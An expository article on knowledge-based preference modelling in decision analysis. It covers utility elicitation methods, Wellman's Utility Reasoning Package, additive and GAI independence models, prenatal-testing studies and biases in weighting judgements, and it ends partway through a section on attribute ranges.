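# The limits of knowledge-based preference modelling: eliciting judgements, maintaining utility knowledge bases, and the alternatives

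## What does it mean to model preferences as knowledge?

A preference model is a formal description of what a person wants, detailed enough for a program or an analyst to work out which of several options that person would prefer. In a knowledge-based preference model, the description consists of explicit statements about which features of a result matter, whether more of a feature is better, whether the value of one feature depends on another, and how much risk the person will accept. A program reasons from these statements much as a medical expert system reasons from statements about diseases and symptoms. The idea joins two fields that diverged after the 1940s. Decision analysis, the applied side of decision theory, had a precise account of preference and risk. Artificial intelligence had methods for storing human knowledge and drawing conclusions from it, but Henrion, Breese and Horvitz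 note in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that AI researchers had paid little attention to what people prefer.

### One choice, in the terms of utility theory

Suppose a traveller is booking a trip to Lisbon. A direct flight costs $400 and takes three hours. A connecting flight costs $180 and usually takes six hours, but one time in ten, passengers miss the connection, spend the night at an airport and take twenty hours. Attributes are the features that distinguish results and that she may care about, here price and duration. An outcome describes a possible result by giving a value for every attribute, so this choice has three outcomes: $400 and three hours, $180 and six hours, and $180 and twenty hours. Her preferences are a ranking of these outcomes, say with the six-hour journey first and the twenty-hour journey last.

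The ranking does not settle which ticket to buy. The direct flight gives her the middle outcome for certain. The connecting flight is a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and to compare the two she has to know how far the middle outcome lies from the best and the worst. A utility function carries that information. It assigns a number to each outcome, in such a way that she should prefer the option with the highest expected utility:

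EU(s) = Σ P(o | s) × U(o)

Here s is an option, the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | s) is the probability of the outcome if she takes that option, and U(o) is its utility. If her utilities are 1 for the cheap six-hour journey, 0.85 for the direct flight and 0 for the night at the airport, the connecting flight has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The direct flight has 0.85, so she should take the connection. Another traveller with the same ranking, who is due at a wedding that evening, might put the direct flight at 0.95, in which case he should pay the $400.

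The size of these numbers has no meaning on its own. Multiplying the first traveller's utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives 120, 105 and 20. The connecting flight then scores 110 against 105, so the advice is the same. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant preserves every choice, because it changes the expected utilities of all options in the same way. Her preferences therefore fix her utilities only up to a scale and a zero point, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

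Other changes do matter. Wellman and Doyle (1992) point out in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* that any transformation that preserves the order of the outcomes is acceptable when there is no uncertainty, but that such a transformation can change the ranking of lotteries. For example, taking square roots turns the three utilities into 1, about 0.92 and 0, which are still in the right order, but the connecting flight still scores 0.9 and now loses. A model that gives advice under risk therefore needs more from the person than a ranking of outcomes.

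### The standard gamble

The classic way to obtain a utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who measured how strongly a person wants something by the risk they will take to get it. The analyst assigns 1 to the best outcome, here the cheap six-hour journey, and 0 to the worst, the night at the airport. The traveller then chooses between the direct flight for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. She takes the gamble at p = 0.99 and the direct flight at p = 0.5. The analyst tries probabilities in between, 0.9 (gamble) and 0.8 (direct flight), until the traveller finds the two options equally good at 0.85. The options then have the same expected utility, so the direct flight is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

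In this small example, the standard gamble is just the original decision at different odds, and she could have skipped it by saying what she would do at 0.9. The method is more useful when there are more outcomes, because each one gets its number by comparison with the same two endpoints, and the formula then ranks lotteries she has not been asked about. The method assumes that she can name the probability at which she finds the two options equally good, although people's answers to such questions contain errors.

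An analyst who wants to compare people needs to choose the endpoints of the utility scale carefully. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013), which deals with advice about prenatal tests, notes that the worst outcome on a list may not be equally bad for everyone. Analysts commonly add the decision maker's own death to the list, presuming that it is equally terrible for all. This puts two patients' numbers on a common scale, but nobody can check the assumption by observing the patients' choices.

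With many attributes, using a separate gamble for each outcome soon becomes impractical, so analysts look for a functional form, which is a formula that builds the utility of an outcome from smaller pieces. The simplest is a sum with one term for each attribute. Each term multiplies a score from 0 to 1 on that attribute by a scaling constant, which measures how much the attribute's whole range matters relative to the ranges of the others. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) describes how a gamble question can also supply a scaling constant. An outcome with one attribute at its best and all others at their worst has a utility equal to that attribute's constant, so the matching probability is the constant. Whether a sum is the right form is a fact about the person's preferences, which stored knowledge can help establish.

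### What can be reused

The knowledge behind a recommendation falls into three layers.

Theorems of utility theory make up the most general layer. They state that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the utility function must have a certain form. They hold for anyone who meets the conditions, whether the decision is about flights or surgery, and a program can use them indefinitely.

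Domain knowledge covers what most people want in one field. For example, travellers prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, and patients prefer more years of healthy life to fewer. A program can reuse such statements across the users in its field, but only as defaults. Wellman (1985), in *Reasoning About Preference Models*, notes that a person may prefer to die sooner than to live on in a vegetative state, despite the general preference for a longer life. This layer also translates technical terms into those of the field. Terms such as risk aversion have exact mathematical definitions that a doctor has no reason to know, and Wellman describes them as "one step away" from being intuitive. Somebody has to work out what each term means for length of life, or for days in hospital, and record the result.

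The rest are personal judgements: the traveller's 0.85, her scaling constants and her exceptions to the defaults. These do not carry over to the next user. They may not carry over to her next trip either, because her objectives may be different, for example if she is travelling to a wedding. Ha and Haddawy treat the utility model as a statement of current objectives, to be obtained anew for each problem.

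### The Utility Reasoning Package

Michael Wellman's master's thesis at MIT is an unusually complete attempt to build the two reusable layers. Its core is a set of programs called the Utility Reasoning Package (URP). A user supplies the probabilities of each option's outcomes and then makes assertions about preferences. The programs derive what they can about the utility function and try to show that some options are better than others.

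Wellman's running example is a real consultation at Tufts-New England Medical Center. A 72-year-old man had a large aneurysm of the abdominal aorta, and his diseased coronary and carotid arteries made surgery on it dangerous. The doctors ranked seven strategies by life expectancy alone, from doing nothing (2.7 years) to treating both sets of arteries where tests indicated it and then repairing the aneurysm (7.4 years).

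In URP a user can start with much less. The first assertion is that utility increases with years of life:

(monotonic-increasing life-years)

This does not specify how much a year is worth, but it is enough for a test called first-order stochastic dominance. One strategy beats another if it gives the patient at least as good a chance of surviving to every point in time, and a better chance of surviving to some. The test removed four of the seven strategies, leaving three: coronary bypass first, both sets of arteries first, and doing nothing. Doing nothing has by far the lowest life expectancy, but it stays in because it is the only strategy with no immediate operation, and a patient who cared enormously about the next few weeks could reasonably choose it. To rule it out, the doctors would need to learn that this patient is not so extremely averse to risk.

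Further assertions pin down the shape of the function. Suppose the patient's attitude to a given gamble over years of life stays the same however many years he starts with. Utility theorists measure risk aversion by the ratio −u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives of the utility of x years. If that ratio is a constant c, then u″(x) + c·u′(x) = 0, and for c other than zero the solution is

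u(x) = a·e^(−cx) + b

URP derives from the assertion that more years are better that a and c must have opposite signs. If the user adds that the patient is risk averse, a must be negative and c positive. If the user instead asserts that the patient is indifferent to risk, the function is a straight line, and maximising expected utility is the same as maximising life expectancy. The original consultation assumed this indifference without stating it, whereas in URP the user can see the assumption and withdraw it.

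Years of life are not all that matters, so Wellman adds four attributes: a disabling stroke, the pain and discomfort of the carotid operation, the pain and discomfort of the bypass, and cost. The user now asserts conditions of utility independence. A group of attributes is utility independent of another attribute if the person's preferences among lotteries over the group stay the same whatever fixed value that other attribute takes. Five assertions, to the effect that any four of the attributes are independent of the fifth in this sense, are enough for URP to derive the multiplicative form:

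1 + k·u(x) = (1 + k·k₁·u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + k·k₅·u₅(x₅))

Each uᵢ is the utility function for one attribute, each kᵢ is that attribute's scaling constant, and k is determined by the kᵢ. When k is zero, a sum replaces the product.

Two of the five assertions look doubtful. A man who expects to live longer may accept more pain from surgery to lower his risk of stroke. So the user withdraws them, and because URP records which conclusions rest on which assertions, it withdraws the multiplicative form too. Wellman then adds two weaker assertions. The first is that the discomforts and cost, taken together, are independent of life-years and stroke. The second is that life-years, cost and the discomfort of the bypass are independent of stroke and the discomfort of the carotid operation.

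Wellman wrote each of URP's theorems as a separate record with a premise and a consequent, rather than burying it in the procedures that use it, as an ordinary program would. The notation is close to the textbook's, and a general interpreter applies the records. One record holds the theorem that if two overlapping groups of attributes are each utility independent of everything else, then so are their union, their intersection, and the parts they do not share. The two new assertions concern groups that overlap in the bypass discomfort and cost, so this pair must be independent of the other three attributes. URP can therefore use a two-tier function, with one part for the pair and another for the remaining three. It also finds a single-level alternative, the multilinear form, which allows more interaction among the attributes but needs 30 scaling constants. URP selects the form with fewer constants,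 which is the two-tier function with seven.

The interpreter works backwards from the form the user hopes to justify, looking for theorems that could establish it. According to Wellman, the store covers all the results of this type in the relevant chapter of the standard textbook, by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, and some later ones. But the programs derive only the structure of the function for problems with several attributes. Once they have derived the two-tier form, the user must find the seven constants with other software, and the programs cannot use the finished function to pick a treatment.

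Wellman sketched how URP might ask for personal judgements, but had not implemented this in 1985. He expected questions about exact points of equality to be harder and more error-prone than simple choices, so his design only asks which of two lotteries the person prefers. Each answer becomes an inequality that the utility function must satisfy, and the questions stop once the inequalities constrain the function tightly enough for the decision at hand.

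### A knowledge base for health

The domain layer of URP is a preference knowledge base for medical decisions, described in the eighth chapter of the thesis and summarized in an appendix. Wellman designed it but implemented none of it. It still shows what someone has to write down to make general theorems useful in one field.

- Attributes, with their scales. "Life-years" runs from zero to a maximum in years. "Health-status" is a container for more specific measures, such as a six-step scale of physical function that runs from full mobility to dependence on others.
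- Qualitative properties. Utility rises with life-years and falls with days in hospital.
- Independence conditions. If insurance pays the bill, cost is independent of everything else. Where no state is worse than death, the ranking of longer and shorter lives does not depend on health, nor the ranking of health states on length of life.
- Ready-made formulas. The best known is the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies years of life by a number between 0 and 1 for the state of health, so that ten years in a state rated 0.8 count as eight healthy ones. Wellman lists the assumptions that justify the formula, among them indifference to risk over years of life.

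The hardest entry is whether people are risk averse about length of life, though it looks like the easiest. Wellman splits the question into whether each extra year adds less value than the one before, whether people discount years that are far off, and whether they value years at some ages more than at others. He gives a reason to expect each extra year to add less, which is that people do the most important things first. He also gives a counterexample, in which a mother might give up a good deal of life expectancy for a better chance of seeing her child graduate. He leaves the answer open and says it is an individual matter. So even in the layer meant for sharing, some entries can only record a question to ask the patient.

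### What the advocates claim

The first advantage of modelling preferences as knowledge is that a program can explain its advice. Medical expert systems of the time could often explain a diagnosis, but rarely why one result of treatment was better than another, because no part of the program represented the comparison. Wellman's example is MYCIN, which recommended drugs for bacterial infections and had a single objective, to cover every likely organism. That was harmless as long as most of the drugs were fairly benign. When treatments carry serious trade-offs, however, a program's hidden objective may differ from the patient's. If the preferences are explicit, a doctor can ask which assumption produced the advice and change that assumption. Henrion and colleagues argue that this insight is worth more to decision makers than the recommendation, since people are unlikely to act on an analysis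 they do not understand.

The next claim is that a store of preference knowledge can be extended piece by piece. A theorist can add a new result to URP by writing one more record, and a doctor can add an exception without disturbing the rest of the store. Wellman and Doyle later proposed that a planning program should build a new utility function for each decision from reusable pieces. In their example, from military transport, one piece might assign a value to moving a type of cargo and another might set the trade-off between cost and delay. They acknowledge that giving an attribute its own utility function already assumes that it is utility independent of the rest. The pieces therefore fit together only if the person's preferences can be separated in the same way.

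A knowledge-based model can also start work without any record of the user's past choices, which matters for a patient who will face this operation once. The best evidence for this is the aneurysm case, where adding one uncontroversial statement ruled out four strategies. But it is a single case, and the result depended mostly on the probabilities. Wellman also tested URP on 18 utility functions from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook. It described all but one correctly and revealed a sign error in one of the book's tables. This is good evidence that the mathematics was right, but it doesn't show whether patients or doctors would find the assertions easy to make.

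The assertions, like the gambles, have to come from each person. The two travellers to Lisbon can share the airline's figure for missed connections, but each has to be asked about the night at the airport. In the decision model described by Chajewska and colleagues, specialists can estimate once, for every user, the chance that a woman of a given age is carrying a child with Down's syndrome and the accuracy of the tests for it. But how a woman weighs a miscarriage caused by the test against the birth of a child with a serious disease varies from person to person, and it considerably influenced which tests the model recommended. Ha and Haddawy draw the same contrast, though they call probabilities only "relatively stable" from problem to problem, and they find it somewhat paradoxical that researchers in their field had put so much more work into eliciting probabilities than utilities.

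## How many judgements does a utility model need?

The three journeys to Lisbon needed only one standard gamble, because the utilities of the best and worst journeys were fixed. But any level of one attribute can occur with any level of the others, so the number of outcomes is the product of the numbers of levels. In 2008 the computer scientists Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier used the example of a flight with three levels of class, three of connections, five of duration and five of delay. With the best and worst of its 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 outcomes set to 1 and 0, the analyst still has to find 223 utilities, using one gamble for each.

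Ten attributes of five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 outcomes, and an eleventh would multiply this by five. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013) reports that women interviewed about prenatal tests valued about ten outcomes an hour. At that pace, valuing every outcome in the flight example would take 22 hours, and the ten-attribute problem would take more than a century without a break. The prenatal decision has five attributes: which test the woman takes, if any (3 levels), whether the fetus has Down's syndrome (2), whether she loses or ends the pregnancy (3), what she knows about the fetus's health (3), and whether she has a successful pregnancy later (2). Together they give 108 outcomes. Simplifying the problem and dropping very unlikely outcomes still left 66.

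### One attribute at a time

Analysts usually avoid this by assuming additive independence, which *Directed expected utility networks* (2016) describes as a very common assumption. Utility is then a sum of scores weighted by scaling constants:

u(x) = k₁v₁(x₁) + k₂v₂(x₂) + … + kₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of outcome x on attribute i, and the local value function vᵢ gives that level a score between 0 and 1. The scaling constants kᵢ sum to 1, so the best outcome has a utility of 1.

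For the flight, class and connections have three levels each. The ends of each scale are fixed at 0 and 1, which leaves one free number each. Duration and delay have five levels each, which leaves three free numbers each. The local value functions therefore need 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 numbers. There are also four scaling constants, but the last follows from the other three, so the total is 8 + 3 = 11, compared with 223 without the assumption.

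The questions also become easier to state. To score a ten-hour flight, the analyst can ask whether the traveller would rather have ten hours for certain or a gamble between the shortest and longest durations. This is a local question because it concerns only duration, whereas a global question asks her to compare complete outcomes. She can answer the local question without knowing the class, connections or delay only because additive independence guarantees that they would not change her answer.

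Local answers can't be added up directly, because the whole range of delays may matter to her five times as much as the whole range of seats. The analyst first has to know where both ends of each local scale fall on the common scale, just as calibrating a thermometer with unknown markings takes two known temperatures.

For each attribute, the analyst takes two anchor outcomes, one with that attribute at its best level and one with it at its worst, while every other attribute stays at a fixed reference level. Standard gambles give the utilities of both anchors, and the difference between them is the scaling constant. With n attributes there are 2n anchor outcomes, or eight for the flight. If the reference levels are the worst ones, all the lower anchors are the same outcome, whose utility is already 0, so only n questions remain, or four for the flight. Since the constants must add up to 1,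 the analyst can use the fourth answer to check the other three.

### Groups that overlap

An additive model cannot describe a traveller who wants a better seat mainly on long flights, since the value she puts on class depends on duration. It may also depend on connections, for example if a business ticket lets her wait for the next plane in a lounge. Generalized additive independence (GAI) allows for this by giving each term a small group of attributes, called a factor, and letting the factors overlap:

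u(x) = u₁(x in group 1) + u₂(x in group 2) + … + uₘ(x in group m)

For the flight, the factors are {delay}, {duration, class} and {class, connections}, so

u(x) = u₁(delay) + u₂(duration, class) + u₃(class, connections)

The factors, written as tables, have 29 entries (5, 15 and 9). Some are redundant, because the analyst can move value from one table to another without changing any total. For each of the three classes, any amount can move from the duration table to the connections table. A constant can also move from either of these to the delay table. These four adjustments leave 29 − 4 = 25 numbers, and fixing the utilities of the best and worst outcomes leaves 23. Chajewska and Koller count the overlaps by inclusion-exclusion and also get 25 (5 + 15 + 9 − 3 − 1 − 1 + 1).

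The freedom to move value between tables makes local questions harder to ask. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, illustrate this with two entries that swap values. In the flight example, suppose the duration table gives a short flight 10 in business class and 5 in economy. Subtract 5 from every business entry in the duration table and add 5 to every business entry in the connections table, then do the reverse for economy. The duration table now shows 5 for business and 10 for economy, yet every complete flight has the same utility as before. The analyst therefore can't tell from these entries alone which seat the traveller prefers, and a question such as "what is a short flight in business class worth to you?" has no definite answer.

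Their remedy is to hold some of the other attributes at reference levels. For each factor, these conditioning attributes are the ones outside it that share another factor with one of its members. For {duration, class} the only one is connections, which shares a factor with class. The analyst can then ask: "Given two connections, would you rather have ten hours in business class for certain, or a gamble between the shortest flight in first class and the longest in economy?" The question need not mention delay, because delay shares no factor with duration or class. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that once the conditioning attributes are fixed, the levels of the remaining attributes do not affect the answer.

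To combine the answers, they use a theorem by Peter Fishburn, who introduced the GAI model. It expresses the utility of any outcome in terms of key outcomes, in which only the attributes of one factor, or of the overlap between factors, depart from their reference levels. Suppose the reference is the worst flight, with a utility of 0. Changing only the delay to its best level raises the utility to 0.20. The shortest duration in first class, with the other attributes at their worst, has a utility of 0.50, and first class with no connections has 0.45. Adding these would count first class twice, so the formula subtracts the utility of changing the class alone, which is 0.15. The best flight therefore scores

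0.20 + 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.15 = 1.00

as it should.

Each factor now has two anchors, so m factors need 2m global questions, or m if the reference outcome is the worst one. The flight has three factors and needs three global questions, one fewer than the additive model, but it needs many more local questions (3 for delay, 13 for duration with class and 7 for class with connections). The total of 26 answers is three more than the 23 free numbers, because the utility of changing the class alone appears in two factors and the best flight has to score 1. An analyst can use the three extra answers to look for contradictions.

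Another way to relax additivity is to assume that each attribute is utility independent of all the others. As *Directed expected utility networks* notes, the function then takes the multilinear form, which was also a candidate in Wellman's programs for the aneurysm patient. This form has one constant for each possible group of attributes. For the flight, that means 15 constants, 14 of them free, plus the 8 numbers in the local value functions. The multiplicative form requires stronger assertions but only one free constant per attribute.

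| Form of the utility function | Free numbers for the flight | Free numbers for ten attributes of five levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No structure | 223 | 9,765,623 |
| Multilinear | 22 | 1,052 |
| GAI | 23 | 183, if the factors are a chain of nine overlapping pairs |
| Multiplicative | 12 | 40 |
| Additive | 11 | 39 |

The multilinear and GAI models are about the same size for the flight, but the number of multilinear constants doubles with each new attribute, while the size of a GAI model depends mainly on its largest factors. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. Its GAI model had 13 factors, none with more than five attributes, and 378 parameters. The example shows how much a known structure can reduce the number of parameters. It doesn't show whether people who rent cars have preferences with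 that structure, because the factors were given in advance and the answers came from randomly generated utility functions.

### Finding out whether independence holds

Additive independence asserts that the traveller cares only about her chances of getting each level of each attribute, and not about which levels occur together. An analyst can test this with two lotteries:

- an even chance of business class on a long flight or economy on a short one
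- an even chance of business class on a short flight or economy on a long one

Both lotteries give her a 50% chance of each class and a 50% chance of each duration. If class and duration are additively independent, she finds the two lotteries equally good, but if she wants to sleep on long flights, she prefers the first.

To see why this tests for a sum, write the indifference as an equation and drop the common factor of one half:

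u(business, long) + u(economy, short) = u(business, short) + u(economy, long)

Moving the economy terms to the other side gives

u(business, long) − u(economy, long) = u(business, short) − u(economy, short)

The upgrade is therefore worth the same on either flight. If this holds for every pair of classes and every pair of durations, the analyst can score class and duration separately and add the scores.

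But one such test covers only two classes and two durations. With three classes and five durations, there are (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 separate equalities to check, even with connections and delay held fixed. For the whole flight, the additive model replaces 225 utilities with 13 numbers before the scale is set, so it implies 212 equalities. Checking them all would cancel the saving in judgements from using the model. In practice, it makes sense to test a few combinations of extreme levels, where a dependence is likely to be largest, and assume the other equalities hold. The result can still be unclear, because people's answers to gambles contain errors and a slight preference for one lottery may be only weak evidence of dependence.

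How hard a GAI model is to test depends on how its factors overlap. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) studies conditional additive independence, which holds when two groups of attributes are additively independent as long as a third group stays fixed. It shows that a graph can represent all such conditions exactly. In the graph for the flight, lines join class to duration and to connections, and no line touches delay. Every path from duration to connections passes through class, so duration and connections are additively independent once class is fixed. An analyst can test this with the same pair of lotteries as before, using durations and connections and stating the same class throughout.

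Other GAI models have no such shortcut. Take three attributes with the factors {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}. Each attribute shares a factor with each of the others, so fixing one does not separate the other two. The model still requires the person to be indifferent between lotteries that give the same chances to every pair of levels within each factor. If each attribute has a good and a bad level, one test compares two lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes. Every outcome in one lottery has an even number of good attributes, and every outcome in the other has an odd number. Few people could say what a preference between these lotteries would reveal about them. Chajewska and Koller report Bacchus and Grove's view that models of this type may be useful but are hard to build into elicitation because they lack an intuitive meaning.

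Asking people directly how their preferences decompose is also difficult. A person can judge the chance of a delay while averaging over everything else, but Chajewska and Koller point out that this doesn't work for utilities. The value of one level of an attribute has no intuitive meaning until the person assumes something about the other attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier call methods for eliciting the structure of "primary importance", since their procedure needs a suitable set of factors before questioning can begin. The count of 23 free numbers for the flight therefore excludes the work of learning that those are the right factors.

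### When the assumption is wrong

Suppose an analyst skips the tests. A traveller's employer is paying for her ticket, and only class and duration differ between her options. These are her true utilities:

| | Short flight | Long flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business class | 1 | 0.7 |
| Economy | 0.9 | 0 |

She would hardly notice the better seat on a short flight but badly wants it on a long one. The analyst assumes additivity and asks for the utility of a short flight in economy. She says 0.9, which becomes the scaling constant for duration. The constants must add up to 1, so the analyst sets the one for class to 0.1 without asking. In the resulting model, a long flight in business class has a utility of only 0.1.

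Now she has to choose between a business seat on the long flight and an economy standby ticket. The standby ticket has an even chance of getting her onto the short flight, and otherwise she takes the long one. In the model, the standby ticket scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 and the business seat scores 0.1, so the analyst recommends standby. By her true utilities, the standby ticket is still worth 0.45, but the business seat is worth 0.7. Following the advice therefore lowers her expected utility by 0.25, a quarter of the distance between her best and worst outcomes. The model gives the wrong advice whenever the chance of the short flight is between about 11% and 78%.

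One more question would have revealed the problem. If she had been asked about business class on the long flight, she would have said 0.7, and the two constants would have added up to 1.6, which is impossible for an additive function. Chajewska and Koller recommend asking a few such redundant questions and comparing the answers with the model's predictions. This takes fewer questions than testing every equality, but it can miss a dependence between levels that the extra questions don't cover.

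### The evidence from prenatal testing

Whether people's preferences decompose in this way is an empirical question. In *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997) interviewed 121 pregnant women who were choosing between chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, two tests that detect Down's syndrome and carry some risk of miscarriage. The women valued separate temporary and lasting outcomes of the decision, as well as some of the complete sequences these could form. They used standard gambles and a visual analogue scale, on which a person marks a point on a line to show how good or bad an outcome is.

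For individual women, the scores for the separate outcomes did not easily predict the scores for whole sequences. They predicted the group's average scores much better. Multiple regression, which finds the best weight for each component, predicted the average visual-analogue scores for the sequences with an R² of 0.85 or 0.82 (1 would be perfect), depending on how the researchers anchored the scale. Kuppermann and colleagues conclude that a doctor advising one patient should ask about whole sequences, but that researchers who want a population average may be able to build it from the parts.

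Chajewska and colleagues take the study as evidence that the utility of an outcome cannot be predicted from the utilities of its attributes. This goes a little further than the experiment supports, because the women rated events and conditions, which are not quite the same as levels of an attribute. Their answers also contained errors that would largely cancel out in an average but would spoil predictions for an individual, so some of the failure may be due to noise. The study is better evidence against predicting a single patient's utilities by adding up the parts than against every form of structure.

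Chajewska and colleagues add an example that is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of anyone's answers. A woman who has had a miscarriage can generally be expected to want another pregnancy, but one who hasn't may prefer not to conceive again. Utility independence requires the direction of a preference to stay the same, so when it can reverse like this, the multilinear and multiplicative forms fail along with the additive one. A GAI model can still represent the preference if it puts miscarriage and future pregnancy in one factor, with utilities elicited for their combinations.

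Chajewska and Koller later looked for such factors in the data from the same study. They note that linear regression had mostly failed to find additive structure in databases of this kind, and that analysts then usually went back to asking about every outcome. Their method allows for several groups in the population, each with its own factors, and searches for the combination of groups and factors that best explains the answers. They applied it to the 51 women who had completed the whole interview, each valuing 22 outcomes by both elicitation methods. For both sets of answers, the best model had three groups, and models scored better when the groups had different factors than when all groups shared the same ones. The models also linked the value of losing a pregnancy to Down's syndrome and to future pregnancy, which makes intuitive sense.

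Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that 51 women are too few to establish this, and their simulations indicate roughly how far short the sample falls. They simulated people with known preferences over three attributes and 12 outcomes. When everyone had the same two overlapping factors, the method needed between 100 and 750 people to recover them. With two groups, it needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to come close. With only 10 to 100 people, it always found one group with a fully additive function and one with no independence, whatever the true structure was.

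If real populations do divide into such groups, that affects what a preference knowledge base can share. Wellman's medical knowledge base was meant to share independence conditions among patients, but the prenatal results tentatively suggest that the factors themselves may differ from one woman to the next. If they do, an analyst would have to establish the structure of each woman's preferences before using it to shorten her interview.

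## Can people give the judgements that the model needs?

The 23 free numbers for the flight are useful only if the traveller's answers are right. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested such answers for about half a century, mostly by asking the same question in two forms that should produce the same number. The two numbers often differ, sometimes by enough to change the advice.

### Two ways to ask about one gamble

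The standard gamble keeps the certain option fixed and varies the probability, so analysts also call it the probability-equivalence method. The certainty-equivalence method keeps the gamble fixed and varies the certain option. Suppose $30 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. An analyst can ask which certain amount is as good as a 50% chance of $30. If the answer is $15, $15 has a utility of 0.5. She can also ask which chance of $30 is as good as $15 for certain. The answer should be 50%, because both questions describe the same point of indifference.

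Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both kinds of question. Each person answered one kind first and later received a linked question of the other kind, to which only one answer was consistent with the first. Four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of asking, all produced serious inconsistencies. Their size depended strongly on how much risk the person had accepted at first and on whether the question was about gains or losses. These results count against expected utility theory, and also against theories in which people distort probabilities in the same way both times, because those theories also predict that the two answers will agree.

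A shift in the reference point fitted the results best. When the question fixes the sure amount at $15, people seem to treat that money as already theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to win another $15 or lose the $15 they have. Because people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they ask for better odds.

Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested this idea on 136 students in San Diego. He gave 70 of them probability-equivalence questions and the other 66 certainty-equivalence questions. Each question was a list of about twenty choices between a fixed option and an alternative that improved from row to row. The instructions did not mention owning or trading, and each student was paid according to one choice picked at random. Among the 122 students who switched only once in every list, the median certainty-equivalence answers were close to the gambles' expected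 values, while the probability-equivalence answers showed clear risk aversion. The odds of a risk-averse answer were between three and four times as high in the probability-equivalence group. A separate group of 76 people who answered both kinds of question showed the same difference.

Sprenger fitted a model in which a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size, on top of the money itself, and estimated λ at 3.4. His model can be worked through for the $15 example. If the certain $15 is the reference point, winning $30 is worth 30 plus a gain of 15, or 45. Winning nothing is worth 0 minus 3.4 × 15, or −51. The gamble is as good as the $15 when

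45q − 51(1 − q) = 15

which gives q = 66/96, or about 69%.

When the even gamble is the reference point, a certain $15 is a loss of 15 compared with the $30 she might have won and a gain of 15 compared with nothing, so it is worth 15 + ½ × 15 − ½ × 3.4 × 15 = −3. If she keeps the gamble, a quarter of the time she expects $30 and gets nothing, and a quarter of the time she expects nothing and gets $30, so the gamble is also worth 15 + ¼ × 30 − ¼ × 3.4 × 30 = −3. The same person, with the same feelings about losses, therefore reports a utility of 0.69 for $15 under one method and 0.5 under the other. She should refuse a 60% chance of $30 in place of $15 if her utility for $15 is 0.69, but accept it if her utility is 0.5.

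In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville proposed a way around part of the problem, which is to compare gambles with other gambles instead of with guaranteed amounts. For example, the analyst can ask what chance of $30 is as good as a 50% chance of $15. If the answer is p, then 0.5 × u($15) = p, so the utility of $15 is 2p. This removes the special attraction of certainty, but it may not remove the influence of the reference point. Sprenger also compared gambles with gambles, and people's attitude to risk still depended to some extent on which gamble he held fixed.

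*Lottery Equivalents* also warns against chained questions, where the analyst builds each question from the last answer. If the traveller says $12 when she means $15, and the next question is about an even chance of $12, the mistake carries over to her second answer and may grow. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that even random slips can systematically distort the utility function in this way, although not in the pattern they had observed.

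### Weights that ignore the range

Scaling constants raise a different difficulty, because each one depends on the range of its attribute. If the fares on offer run from $180 to $400, that range may matter a great deal. If a sale brings the highest fare down to $200, the range is only $20, so the constant for price has to shrink. People readily answer the question "How important is price to you?" even though it specifies no range.

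Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people adjust their weights when the attribute ranges change. Their index equals 1 when the weights change as much as the theory requires and 0 when they do not change. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. People did worse when they stated the ratios between weights directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

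How people are asked matters a good deal. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. In direct weighting, people rate the importance of each attribute, and the range sensitivity index was 0.12. In swing weighting, they imagine an option that is worst on every attribute and judge how much it would help to move each one to its best level, and the index was 0.62. In the trade-off method, they say how much of one attribute they would give up to improve another, and the index was between 0.63 and 0.78.

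Even 0.62 may not be good enough. Monat describes a buyer choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord is the best on fuel economy, performance and style, and the Cavalier is the worst or joint worst on each. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other attributes 0.1. The analyst then scores the cars on each attribute from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, so the Cavalier gets 10 for price and the Accord gets 0.

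Monat's corrected weights imply that the buyer's 0.7 referred to a price range of about $8,000. The $200 between these cars is a fortieth of that, so the weight on price should be divided by forty before the analyst rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The ranges of the other attributes have also shrunk, though much less, and the correct weight for price comes out at 0.179. Applying Monat's weights to the three cars gives these totals:

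| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (index 0) | 0.700 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial (index 0.62) | 0.507 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full (index 1) | 0.179 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

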